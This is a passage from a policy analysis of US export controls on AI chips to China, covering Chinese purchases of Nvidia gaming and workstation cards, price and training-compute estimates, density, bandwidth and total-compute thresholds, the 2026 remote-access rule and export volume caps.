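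According to Reuters, the companies want the cards mainly for inference. But ByteDance and others have also tested them for training. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, Liu's original report in The Information, cites three people with direct knowledge who say that companies can train models by connecting large numbers of the cards. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the tests were early and involved pre-training small models. This is consistent with the Puro-2B run, but the reports don't give the size of the models or the speed per card, so they don't show that the result extends to larger models.

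Nvidia was also developing a server rack that would hold 256 of the cards and have the peak speed of about 78 H100s. It has put the project on hold while it waits for guidance from the US and Chinese governments. The rack would make large clusters much easier to build, since buyers would no longer have to design their own servers for desktop cards. It would also weaken the claim that Nvidia neither designs nor markets the card for data centers.

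### Modified gaming GPUs

Chinese workshops that refit gaming GPUs mainly add memory and replace the cooler with a blower. An ordinary gaming cooler spreads hot air inside the computer case, while a blower pushes it out at one end, so several cards can sit close together in a server.

Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU, which is now banned* reports that in September 2025 dealers offered modified RTX 5090s with up to 80 or even 128 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Limited memory is one of the main problems of training on gaming cards. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 35 cards with 32 gigabytes each but only 14 with 80 gigabytes. The modification does not change the card's TPP or speed up its processor or its links to other cards.

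Chinese AI companies have also used modified versions of the permitted RTX 4090D. The Russian site Astera's *Китайские ИИ-компании начали продавать RTX 4090D на фоне падения спроса* reported in April 2025 that some were selling cards with extra memory from their servers for up to $5,500 each. They no longer needed all their hardware because data-center utilization had fallen to as little as 20 percent. Astera is a minor outlet and names no companies, but if the report is right, the market went from a surplus to a severe shortage in about eighteen months.

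There is no reliable count of modified cards. They are easy to confuse with ordinary cards in purchase figures, because workshops modify cards that someone has already bought.

### Beijing's restrictions

The Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips and has restricted several Nvidia products. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them.

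Thirteen months later, the *Financial Times* listed the same card, the RTX Pro 6000D, among the three that Chinese companies bought most. The companies must have found a way around the regulator's instruction, or the regulator must have relaxed it. The companies had also changed their minds about the card. According to Reuters, they first considered it too expensive and hoped Washington would allow better chips, but those hopes had faded by 2026. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its market price in China has doubled.

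Chinese customs added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods on May 15, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* attributes this to a *Financial Times* report based on a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia sold the card to Chinese gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers had also been buying it.

The card stayed on the market after the ban. In November 2026, the manufacturer Colorful raised its dealer price for the RTX 5090D V2 by 2,200 to 3,300 yuan (about $330 to $490), according to trade sources cited in Tamindir's *Colorful, Çin'de RTX 50 Kartlarına Zam Yaptı*. Colorful may have been selling older stock or getting the processors another way.

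The RTX Pro 5500 could face a similar ban. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the *Financial Times* that regulators were asking companies whether they really needed the card, and that the answer would be yes. But as of December, the Chinese government had not clearly approved bulk purchases. If it refuses, most of the orders will not go through, even if Washington allows the sales.

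### Supply and prices in November 2026

Gaming cards were available in China in November, but at very high prices. Traders in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, considered their supply adequate because they had built up stocks and local demand was weak, according to Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*. The RTX 5090's price had fallen from more than 60,000 yuan in October to about 50,000 yuan ($7,500), compared with about 25,000 yuan on the gray market in September 2025.

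The high prices had several causes. Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise* linked the October increase to the construction of AI data centers. Memory had also become more expensive, dealers had been speculating, and rumors had spread that Nvidia would cut production of gaming cards. Prices fell after Nvidia denied the rumors. In Germany, the RTX 5090 cost more than 5,000 euros in September 2026, up from 2,329 euros at launch. Hintze's *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke* reports claims that Chinese AI companies were hoarding the card, but a price increase cannot show who is buying.

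At these prices, gaming and workstation cards have lost much of the advantage that IAPS described. The table shows the cost of matching one H100's peak speed, measured by TPP. It uses Schultheis and Alistarh's H100 price of $30,000 and excludes the cost of servers and networks.

| Chip | Price per chip | Price for the peak speed of one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at its US launch price | $1,999 | $4,700 |
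| RTX 5090 on the Chinese gray market, September 2025 | $3,500 | $8,300 |
| RTX 5090 in Shenzhen, November 2026 | $7,500 | $17,700 |
| RTX Pro 5500, price of the October orders | $11,400 | At least $37,500 |
| H100 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered more than six times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100, slightly above IAPS's range of three to six. By November 2026, the ratio in Shenzhen had fallen to 1.7. The RTX Pro 5500 costs more than an H100 for the same speed, but its memory costs little more than a third as much per gigabyte, which helps with inference.

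Chinese companies still order it because they cannot buy an H100 at the normal price. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times as much, which would put an H100 at $45,000 to $60,000. Legal alternatives were also becoming scarcer. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed data-center chips of the H100's generation to China in November, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported new limits on how much computing power Nvidia's cloud partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers.

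### A million cards in H100s

The *Financial Times* did not break down the million cards by model, so their total speed is uncertain. If all had a TPP just under 4,800, the limit for a permitted workstation card, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 300,000 H100s. If all were RTX 5090s, they would match about 420,000 H100s. The actual figure could be below 300,000, because some permitted cards are well under the limit.

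For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s reached China illegally through the end of 2025. It is 90 percent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI also measures chips by their peak speed, and the 660,000 figure is roughly a third of its estimate of China's total computing power.

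Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that had gone missing on their way to legitimate customers, according to indictments and news investigations. It scaled up the total, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light. For the second, it estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips in China and how many chips each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit trade, reports that smuggling has continued since then, with universities among the buyers.

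One year's purchases of gaming and workstation cards were therefore about half Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. They exceeded the roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s that Epoch AI estimates China legally imported before the April 2025 license requirement. But the smuggled chips are far more useful for training large models, because most have fast memory and NVLink.

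Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in one year, which is already within the range of hundreds of thousands to millions that IAPS expected over ten years. However, IAPS did not simulate workstation cards, and the million cards belong to many separate companies.

IAPS's forecast that the stockpile would have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips is harder to check. If all 3.5 million chips in the 2026 supply had 60 percent of an H100's speed, the figure IFP gave for the Ascend 910C in inference, the million cards would have 14 to 20 percent of those chips' computing power, which agrees with the forecast. But if only 2.5 million of the chips were made in China and they were no faster on average than the imported cards, the share would be 40 percent. IAPS compared total stocks rather than a single year's supply, so the 2026 purchases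 can't confirm or refute its forecast.

### From cards to training runs

The number of cards a training run needs follows from its total operations and the speed each card sustains. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. At 192 TFLOP/s, the speed per card in the second phase of Puro-2B, the calculation for GPT-4 is:

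2 × 10^25 / (1.92 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 1.04 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 29 million GPU-hours

A 100-day run lasts 2,400 hours, so it would require about 12,000 RTX 5090s. Training Grok 4 took 25 times as many operations and would require about 300,000.

Both numbers assume, optimistically, that thousands of gaming cards can work as efficiently as 96 did. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 data-center GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If they were A100s and ran for 100 days, each sustained about 93 TFLOP/s, or 30 percent of its 16-bit peak. An RTX 5090 at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak would sustain only 63 TFLOP/s.

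| Assumed speed per card | Cards for GPT-4's compute in 100 days | Cards for Grok 4's compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at the Puro-2B speed (192 TFLOP/s) | 12,000 | 300,000 |
| Permitted card with 71 percent of that speed (136 TFLOP/s) | 17,000 | 430,000 |
| RTX 5090 at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak (63 TFLOP/s) | 37,000 | 920,000 |

Even 30 percent could be too high for gaming cards, because they have less memory and slower links than A100s. For example, a conventional model with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Its parameters and gradients alone fill 1.6 terabytes, so a pipeline of 80 cards would hold 20 gigabytes on each, and 12,000 cards would make 150 pipelines. With 16 million tokens per step, each pipeline would receive only 26 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The cards would then be idle 75 percent of the time,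 by the formula for a simple schedule, and the run would take more than a year instead of 100 days.

Quadrupling the batch size would cut the idle share to 43 percent, though the model might improve less per token. Interleaving and other schedules would reduce idle time further. Cards with extra memory would also help, because they allow shorter pipelines, which leave more layers on each card to interleave. A skilled team might therefore complete such a run with a few tens of thousands of cards, but no published run on gaming cards has come close to this scale.

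A training run on the scale of Grok 4 is much less realistic. The 300,000 cards would draw up to 173 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. If each card failed once in five years, one would fail every nine minutes on average. The owner would also need to gather in one cluster nearly a third of the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026, or connect several sites with low-communication training methods.

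The million cards make up the country's total capacity, but they have many owners, who mostly bought them for other work. A single training run can use only the cards that one developer controls or can rent. A GPT-4-sized run needs 1 to 4 percent of the total, so several large companies could probably assemble enough. Tansun's order for 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s would alone exceed the 17,000 permitted cards that the table lists for such a run, if Nvidia delivers them all and they reach the Puro-2B utilization.

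OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and better training methods have since reduced the computing power needed to match it. A cluster that could train GPT-4 would therefore be useful, but its owner would still be far behind the developers of the most advanced models.

### What enforcement could change

IAPS estimates that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of gaming GPUs the stockpiler acquires by a factor of about 3.2, so a million cards would become about 320,000. That would still be more than enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, but would make the largest runs much harder.

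IAPS advises the Bureau to refuse license exceptions to companies on US restricted lists and to companies with close ownership ties or partnerships with them. It also recommends refusing exceptions for any future gaming GPU that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. To use the remaining exceptions, exporters would have to investigate their customers and look for signs of smuggling. IAPS also wants the Bureau to monitor where gaming GPUs go, and it supported raising the Bureau's budget from $191 million to $223 million for 2025.

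These measures work through the license exception, so they apply to cards above the TPP limit, such as the RTX 5090. They would not affect workstation cards below the thresholds, which need no exception. Two of the three cards Chinese companies bought most in 2026 were workstation cards, and so is the RTX Pro 5500. IAPS's estimate of a threefold reduction therefore probably does not hold for the 2026 market, where much of the demand has moved to cards Nvidia can sell freely.

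Customer checks would be more useful if the Bureau also required them for workstation cards. IAPS advises manufacturers not to sell high-end gaming GPUs to distributors if there is a reasonable risk that the cards will end up in a data center. That risk is obvious when an internet company orders a million workstation cards, since it can't have a million designers who need one. Nvidia is unlikely to apply the same principle to workstation cards voluntarily, because it would have to turn down tens of billions of dollars in orders.

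IAPS also recommends that manufacturers void the warranty and end support for gaming GPUs used in data centers. This would probably have little effect. Workshops that replace a card's memory have presumably given up the warranty already, and gray-market buyers may never have had one. Withholding software updates could hurt data centers more, but only if Nvidia can tell which cards they are using, and gamers download the same drivers.

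Retail sales within the United States are another gap. An American shop does not need a license to sell an RTX 5090 to a customer in the store, because the sale is not an export. A customer who then sends the card to China becomes the exporter. Shops could ask buyers of fast cards to sign a declaration that they will not export them without authorization. This would warn people who do not know the rules and make it harder for smugglers to claim ignorance in court. It would not stop smugglers willing to lie unless shops also limited the number of cards per customer and reported suspicious purchases. Buying cards one at a time is a slow way to fill a cluster of 12,000, so declarations would matter most for the small dealers who supply the gray market.

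## What calculations from chip specifications show about tighter thresholds

Chinese companies now buy hundreds of thousands of permitted cards, and the US government could respond by tightening the thresholds. Because manufacturers publish their chips' specifications, anyone can calculate which products a stricter limit would cover and how a chip designer or buyer could get around it.

### What a density limit prevents

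A limit on TPP alone is easy to avoid. A designer could divide one fast chip into four slower ones, each with a TPP just under 4,000, and a buyer could put all four in a server. The 2023 density limit makes this harder, because dividing a design into smaller chips reduces TPP and area in proportion, so the density stays the same.

A density limit in effect sets a minimum amount of silicon for a given amount of computing power:

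minimum silicon area = TPP / density limit

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19. Data-center chips with densities just below 3.2 would need about 4,950 square millimeters of silicon, six times as much, to reach the same TPP.

The data-center clause leaves a gap in this limit. It exempts the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, while the L4, a data-center card with the same die design, needs a license. Tom's Hardware lists the same TPP for both cards, 1,936, but the gaming card runs at a higher clock speed. Nvidia advertises 641 trillion 8-bit operations per second for it, assuming sparse matrices, which works out to a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7. The RTX 4070 Ti is about a third faster than the L4, although it has half as much memory.

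### What removing the data-center clause would restrict

Without the clause, gaming and workstation cards would face the same density limits as data-center chips. The table shows the effect on Nvidia's RTX 50 series and three cards from AMD and Intel. The TPP values are calculated from the manufacturers' specifications, without the speedup for sparse matrices.

| Card | US launch price | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Without the clause |
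|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | Restricted already |
| RTX 5090D V2 | China only | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | Newly restricted |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 3,600 | 378 | 9.5 | Newly restricted |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | 2,810 | 378 | 7.4 | Newly restricted |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | 1,980 | 263 | 7.5 | Newly restricted |
| RTX 5060 Ti | $379 or $429 | 1,520 | 181 | 8.4 | Permitted |
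| RTX 5060 | $299 | 1,230 | 181 | 6.8 | Permitted |
| RTX 5050 | $249 | 840 | 149 | 5.7 | Permitted |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | $599 | 3,110 | 357 | 8.7 | Newly restricted |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | $299 or $349 | 1,640 | 199 | 8.3 | Newly restricted |
| Intel Arc B580 | $249 | 1,860 | 272 | 6.9 | Newly restricted |

All of these cards have densities well above 3.2. The three that would remain permitted are exempt only because the density limits start at a TPP of 1,600. Removing that minimum would affect ordinary products, including a $249 Intel card that is an unlikely choice for training a large model.

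Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, so any estimate of the affected share of the market is rough. Suppose that 30 to 50 percent of the gaming cards it sells are RTX 5070s or faster, with an average price of $750, and that the rest cost $330 on average. The newly restricted cards would then bring in about half to two thirds of its revenue from gaming cards. The share would differ in China, where buyers may prefer other models.

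Manufacturers could keep some of this business by slowing their cards down. A TPP cut of less than 3 percent would be enough for the RX 9060 XT, while the RTX 5070 would need a cut of about 19 percent. Gamers would hardly notice if the cut affected only the matrix units, which do most of the AI computation and which games use mainly to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

That solution does not work for the fastest cards. TPP also counts the ordinary 32-bit units that draw graphics, and on Nvidia's current cards those units alone reach half the listed TPP. With its matrix units switched off, an RTX 5080 would still have a TPP of 1,800, so Nvidia would also have to slow its graphics units by about 11 percent. The RTX 5090's die is large enough to allow a TPP of just under 2,400, but its graphics units alone reach about 3,350.

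The best permitted card for AI buyers would be about half as fast as today's. The RTX Pro 5500, the workstation card that Chinese companies ordered in the millions, has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and presumably uses the same die. Without the clause, it would need a license, because at a TPP just under 4,800 its density would be 6.4. Nvidia could offer a version with a TPP just under 2,400, but matching an H100 would then take 6.6 cards instead of 3.3, and twice as many servers and network connections.

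The Bureau could also remove the clause but keep License Exception NAC for gaming cards. Exporters could then still sell RTX 5080s to China after notifying the Bureau. For many other countries under the rule, a second exception created in 2024 requires a purchase order but no notice, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). This version would cost the industry much less and give the Bureau some of the information about gaming card sales that IAPS wants it to collect, but the Bureau would have to process many more notices.

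### Two ways around a density limit

A designer can lower a chip's density by using more silicon for the same speed. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,936 has a density below 3.2 if its die is larger than 605 square millimeters, about twice the L4's 294.

Nvidia did almost exactly this with the L20. It has a TPP of 1,912, so it calculates about as fast as the L4, and its die is about 610 square millimeters. According to Tom's Hardware, it has 48 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 864 GB/s, compared with the L4's 24 gigabytes and 300 GB/s. The density limit forced Nvidia to use more silicon, but Chinese buyers got a card that was better for running large models.

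The extra silicon is not very expensive compared with the price of an AI card. A standard 300-millimeter wafer fits about 200 dies of 294 square millimeters or 90 of 605. With an average of one defect per 1,000 square millimeters, about 150 of the small dies or 49 of the large ones would be flawless. If the wafer cost $16,000, each flawless small die would cost about $107 and each flawless large one about $327. The actual difference would be smaller, because a designer who needs a slow chip can switch off the defective parts of a large die and still sell it.

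Buyers can also choose chips with a TPP below 1,600, which have no density limit. About ten of them together match the specified performance of one H100. Nvidia's L2 is a data-center chip of this kind, and the RTX 5060 Ti would be the best gaming card still permitted if the clause were removed.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Chips to match an H100 | Silicon needed (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 1 | 814 |
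| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 1,660 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,520 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 1,890 |
| L4 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 3,050 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | 8.3 | 5,060 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 5,460 |

At launch prices, the 10.4 RTX 5060 Tis with 16 gigabytes each would cost about $4,500, slightly less than the RTX 5090s needed for the same peak speed. The main drawback of the smaller cards is lost efficiency. In the earlier example, 1,000 RTX 5090s trained a model with 70 billion parameters. Matching their peak speed takes about 4,400 RTX 5060 Tis, each with half the memory. These would form about 126 pipelines of 35 cards, and each pipeline would receive only 8 of the 1,025 sequences in a batch. The simple schedule would then leave the cards idle 81 percent of the time. Interleaving could not help, because it needs at least as many micro-batches as stages. The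 best arrangement of RTX 5090s at the same batch size was idle only 19 percent of the time, so the smaller cards would take about four times as long to train the model.

The Bureau could close this route by applying density limits to chips below 1,600, but a limit of 3.2 would restrict every card in the gaming table. The Bureau would also have to regulate large numbers of cheap chips that matter little for AI. Small chips are a poor substitute for large ones in training, so the 1,600 floor probably weakens the controls less than the data-center clause does.

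### Ordinary processors above the thresholds

Even the existing thresholds restrict some products that the government probably didn't intend to cover. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found that the rules already covered several central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run computers. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full license for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to qualify for the NAC exception, which requires notice.

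CPUs exceed the thresholds because their designers have added matrix units, which let a server run AI models without a separate GPU. CSET calculates a CPU's speed by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, and each performs 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores at their boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, it reaches 380 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies total about 1,530 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.0 and 3A090.b covers it.

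At the processor's base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP would be only about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it would fall below every limit. CSET notes that the Bureau had not specified which clock speed to use for CPUs, and asks it to set a standard. Lower thresholds would raise such questions for many more products.

CSET expects American designers to respond by disabling the matrix units in CPUs for China. Intel did something similar when it switched off a set of vector instructions in its 2021 desktop CPUs, first by updating the processors' internal code and later physically. The more serious consequence could be that Chinese companies stop trusting American suppliers and switch early to domestic CPUs, even for models that remain permitted. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, across all its products.

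But exempting CPUs would let Chinese companies move some work to them, freeing scarce AI chips for training. Alibaba's cloud service, for example, advertises Xeons for running AI models. CSET presents considerations on both sides but recommends neither choice.

### Why IAPS would keep the clause for now

IAPS would keep the data-center clause only until someone proposes a technical definition that designers cannot exploit. For example, Nvidia adjusted one specification in each of the L20 and L2 to fit the rule. A definition based on a product's purpose is vaguer, but officials can apply it to a card designed to fall just below every numerical threshold. IAPS also recommends that manufacturers make gaming GPUs technically more distinct from data-center GPUs, so that the Bureau could restrict one without affecting the other.

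The 2026 orders have weakened the case for waiting. When IAPS made its recommendation, the most powerful exempt products were gaming cards with little memory. The exemption now also appears to cover the RTX Pro 5500, which has 84 gigabytes of memory. The card's largest customers are internet companies that want it for AI.

Memory size could separate the cards more precisely. None of the gaming cards in the table has more than 32 gigabytes, so the Bureau could limit the clause to cards with no more than that. This would require a license for the RTX Pro 5500 and would not affect gamers. But some designers and engineers outside China's AI industry would lose access to the card, and the rule would be open to the kind of evasion that IAPS expects. Nvidia could sell the same processor with 32 gigabytes, and Chinese workshops already add memory to gaming cards after import.

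### Memory bandwidth as an additional limit

The license requirement for the H20 in April 2025 was an early sign that the US government had begun to consider memory bandwidth as well as computing speed. The government's notice to Nvidia isn't public, but press reports in 2025 put the new limit at 1,400 GB/s.

Nvidia's redesigned chips fit that figure. The first RTX 5090D had the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, 1,792 GB/s. The V2 has a quarter less, 1,344 GB/s, with the same TPP of about 4,750. According to the same press reports, the RTX Pro 6000D is also just below 1,400 GB/s.

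The 25 percent cut in memory bandwidth mainly affects inference. A card reads the whole model for each token it generates, so for a single user, the RTX 5090D could run a 14-gigabyte model at up to 128 tokens per second, and the V2 can run it at up to 96. In training, the card uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once. With a sequence of 4,096 tokens and 16-bit parameters, the V2 spends about 18 times as long calculating with a layer's parameters as reading them, even at the full speed its TPP implies. Some other training steps depend more on memory speed, but the cut should slow training only slightly.

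Buyers can get around a bandwidth limit for each chip the same way they get around a TPP limit, by combining several chips. Three RTX 5090D V2s together have slightly more memory bandwidth than an H20 and six times its TPP. However, they have only 72 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H20's 96, and they need to exchange results while generating each token. If the three cards share every layer of an 80-layer model, they exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Even at 20 microseconds each, these exchanges would add 3.2 milliseconds to the time each token takes. A company serving many users could avoid most of these exchanges by giving each card its own block of layers, but each user would wait longer.

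A bandwidth limit affects far fewer gamers than a density limit. The RTX 5090 is the only card in the table that exceeds a limit of 1,400 GB/s, and it already needs a license or an exception. The RTX 5090D V2 is just below the limit, and the RTX 5080 has only 960 GB/s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used bandwidth again in its January 2026 rule, but set the limit for case-by-case review much higher, at 6,500 GB/s. The rule's TPP limit of 21,000 is just above the MI325X's TPP of 20,919. The bandwidth limit prevents a slow chip with exceptionally fast memory, such as a much improved H20, from getting the same review. The Bureau also requires applicants to declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption. The required laboratory tests make the Bureau less dependent on the manufacturer's data sheet.

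### Limits on total computing power

A buyer can always respond to limits on each chip by using more chips. A limit on a system's total computing speed would address this directly. The United States already has one for China, the supercomputer rule that IFP used to estimate the largest lawful cluster of H20s. It requires a license for chips that the exporter knows are going into a supercomputer, which includes any system that performs at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second. The H20 performs 74 trillion per second in Nvidia's 32-bit matrix format, so about 2,700 H20s reach the limit. About the same number of RTX 4090Ds would reach it, since that chip is about equally fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

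The supercomputer rule counts chips below the 3A090 thresholds, but it is hard to enforce. A distributor selling gaming cards may not know they will end up in one cluster. The rule also counts only the computing power within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters), so an operator can stay under the limit by spreading the servers over a larger space.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared on November 16 and took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*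 (2026), Chinese companies had been going to neighboring countries to rent chips they could not lawfully buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of AI chips.

The table shows how many chips fit within 12 million TPP, and whether the new requirement applies to exports of the chip.

| Chip | TPP | Number within 12 million TPP | Covered by the new requirement? |
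|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, a newer data-center GPU | 36,000 | 333 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 2,550 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,070 | No |

This is little computing power for a developer of large models. At 40 percent utilization, 757 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than Ant used for Ling-Plus but about an eighth of what training GPT-4 took. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 with these chips would take just over two years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that the government never enforced, would have allowed exports of more than twice as much computing power without a license.

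### Whether weaker chips count toward the total

The license requirement covers the chips listed in 3A090 (except memory, which is controlled separately), computers that contain them, and related software and technology. The data-center clause exempts the RTX 4090D from 3A090, and the H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds. An exporter can therefore send RTX 4090Ds to a data center in Malaysia without a license under this rule, no matter how many the data center already rents to Chinese customers.

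It is less clear whether those cards count toward the 12 million when the data center also orders H100s. National Law Review describes aggregate TPP as the sum across all the chips in a group, which would include weaker ones. WilmerHale describes it as the sum of the "advanced chips and listed equipment", which suggests that only controlled hardware counts. A data center that rents 500 H100s and 1,000 RTX 4090Ds to Chinese companies would have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million from the H100s and 4.7 million from the RTX 4090Ds. If both count, the total is 12.6 million and the next shipment of H100s needs a license, but if only the H100s count, the total is 7.9 million.

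The license requirement does not cover a data center that contains only permitted cards. The rule also lets the Bureau tell a company that "specified" items need a license, so it could respond with individual notices, as it did with the H20.

The rule also does not restrict a Chinese company from building a cluster at home with permitted chips that are already in China, such as RTX 4090Ds or RTX Pro 5500s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around the controls through data centers "in third countries". National Law Review adds that chips installed in the United States have never been exported, so the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from American data centers either.

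### How well a total can be enforced

The rule counts linked data centers together to stop operators from dividing their capacity among several buildings, each just below the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, and that digital links count. Two sites that one company operates together would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether two unrelated providers' data centers would count as linked if a Chinese customer rented 700 H100s from each and synchronized them every hundred training steps with a method such as DiLoCo. The providers might not know about each other.

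Chips can also come under the requirement after installation. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator of a foreign data center would need authorization if the data center later started providing restricted access. Data centers that were already providing a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue.

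To enforce the limit, the Bureau depends on exporters and data centers to identify the customers. An exporter has to collect information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If a data center refuses to provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. The rule makes an exception for data centers that serve Chinese companies only with systems for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

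These checks create costs for data centers that have few or no Chinese customers. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists several things companies still cannot predict, including how the Bureau will judge license applications and what happens to a data center that applies but receives no license within the 90 days. WilmerHale also questions whether current law allows the Bureau to regulate access to computing power as a service. The Bureau supported a bill that would grant this authority, but Congress has not passed it.

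### Caps on the volume of exports

The January 2026 rule also limits totals, but through a condition that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half of American sales. This cap counts units of one product sold across the whole country, while the November rule counts computing power at one data center or a group of linked ones.

If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, the January cap would allow up to 500,000 for China. Their aggregate TPP would be about 7.9 billion, roughly 660 times what a foreign data center can provide to Chinese companies without triggering the November requirement. That would be enough chips for several very large training runs, though the Bureau must still approve each license under the January rule and could approve far fewer chips than the cap allows.

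Unlike a technical threshold, a volume cap discourages manufacturers from designing chips only for China, since the allowance for such chips is zero. The January rule reinforces this by requiring that a chip was already commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't get a new chip to qualify by designing it just below the limits, as it did with the H20 and the RTX 4090D.

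The January cap applies only to chips that need a license, so it does not affect the permitted cards that Chinese companies are buying. Extending the cap to these cards would stop sales of the RTX 5090D V2 and other China-specific cards. It would also limit sales of the RTX Pro 5500. If American customers bought 300,000 of them, Nvidia could sell 150,000 to China, compared with reported orders of 6 million or more.

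The government could impose such a cap without defining a data-center chip, but it would need a new license or notification requirement for products that are now freely exportable. The cap could also leave Chinese gamers short of cards, since half of American sales might be less than they normally buy. The government could reduce this problem by applying the cap only to cards with a lot of memory. Because a national cap doesn't restrict who receives the cards, one large company could still buy most of those allowed and put them in a single cluster. At 136 TFLOP/s per card, the earlier estimate for permitted cards, 150,000 RTX Pro 5500s would be almost nine times the number needed for a 100-day training run on the scale of GPT-4.

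## What past limits on interconnect speed achieved

A cluster of weak chips depends on the links between them, so a government could restrict those links as well as the chips. The first version of the US export rule covered fast chips only if they also had fast links. Nvidia also restricts how its gaming GPUs exchange data, presumably to protect its sales of data-center GPUs.

### The 600 GB/s threshold

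The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced entry 3A090, which originally required a license only for chips that met both of two conditions. A chip's speed multiplied by the bit length had to reach 4,800, the same figure as the later TPP limit, and its links had to carry at least 600 GB/s in total. That total covered traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to ordinary memory, so it included NVLink and PCIe.

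The thresholds were just low enough to cover the A100. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a value of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s. Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing either the processor or the links. In late 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 GB/s.

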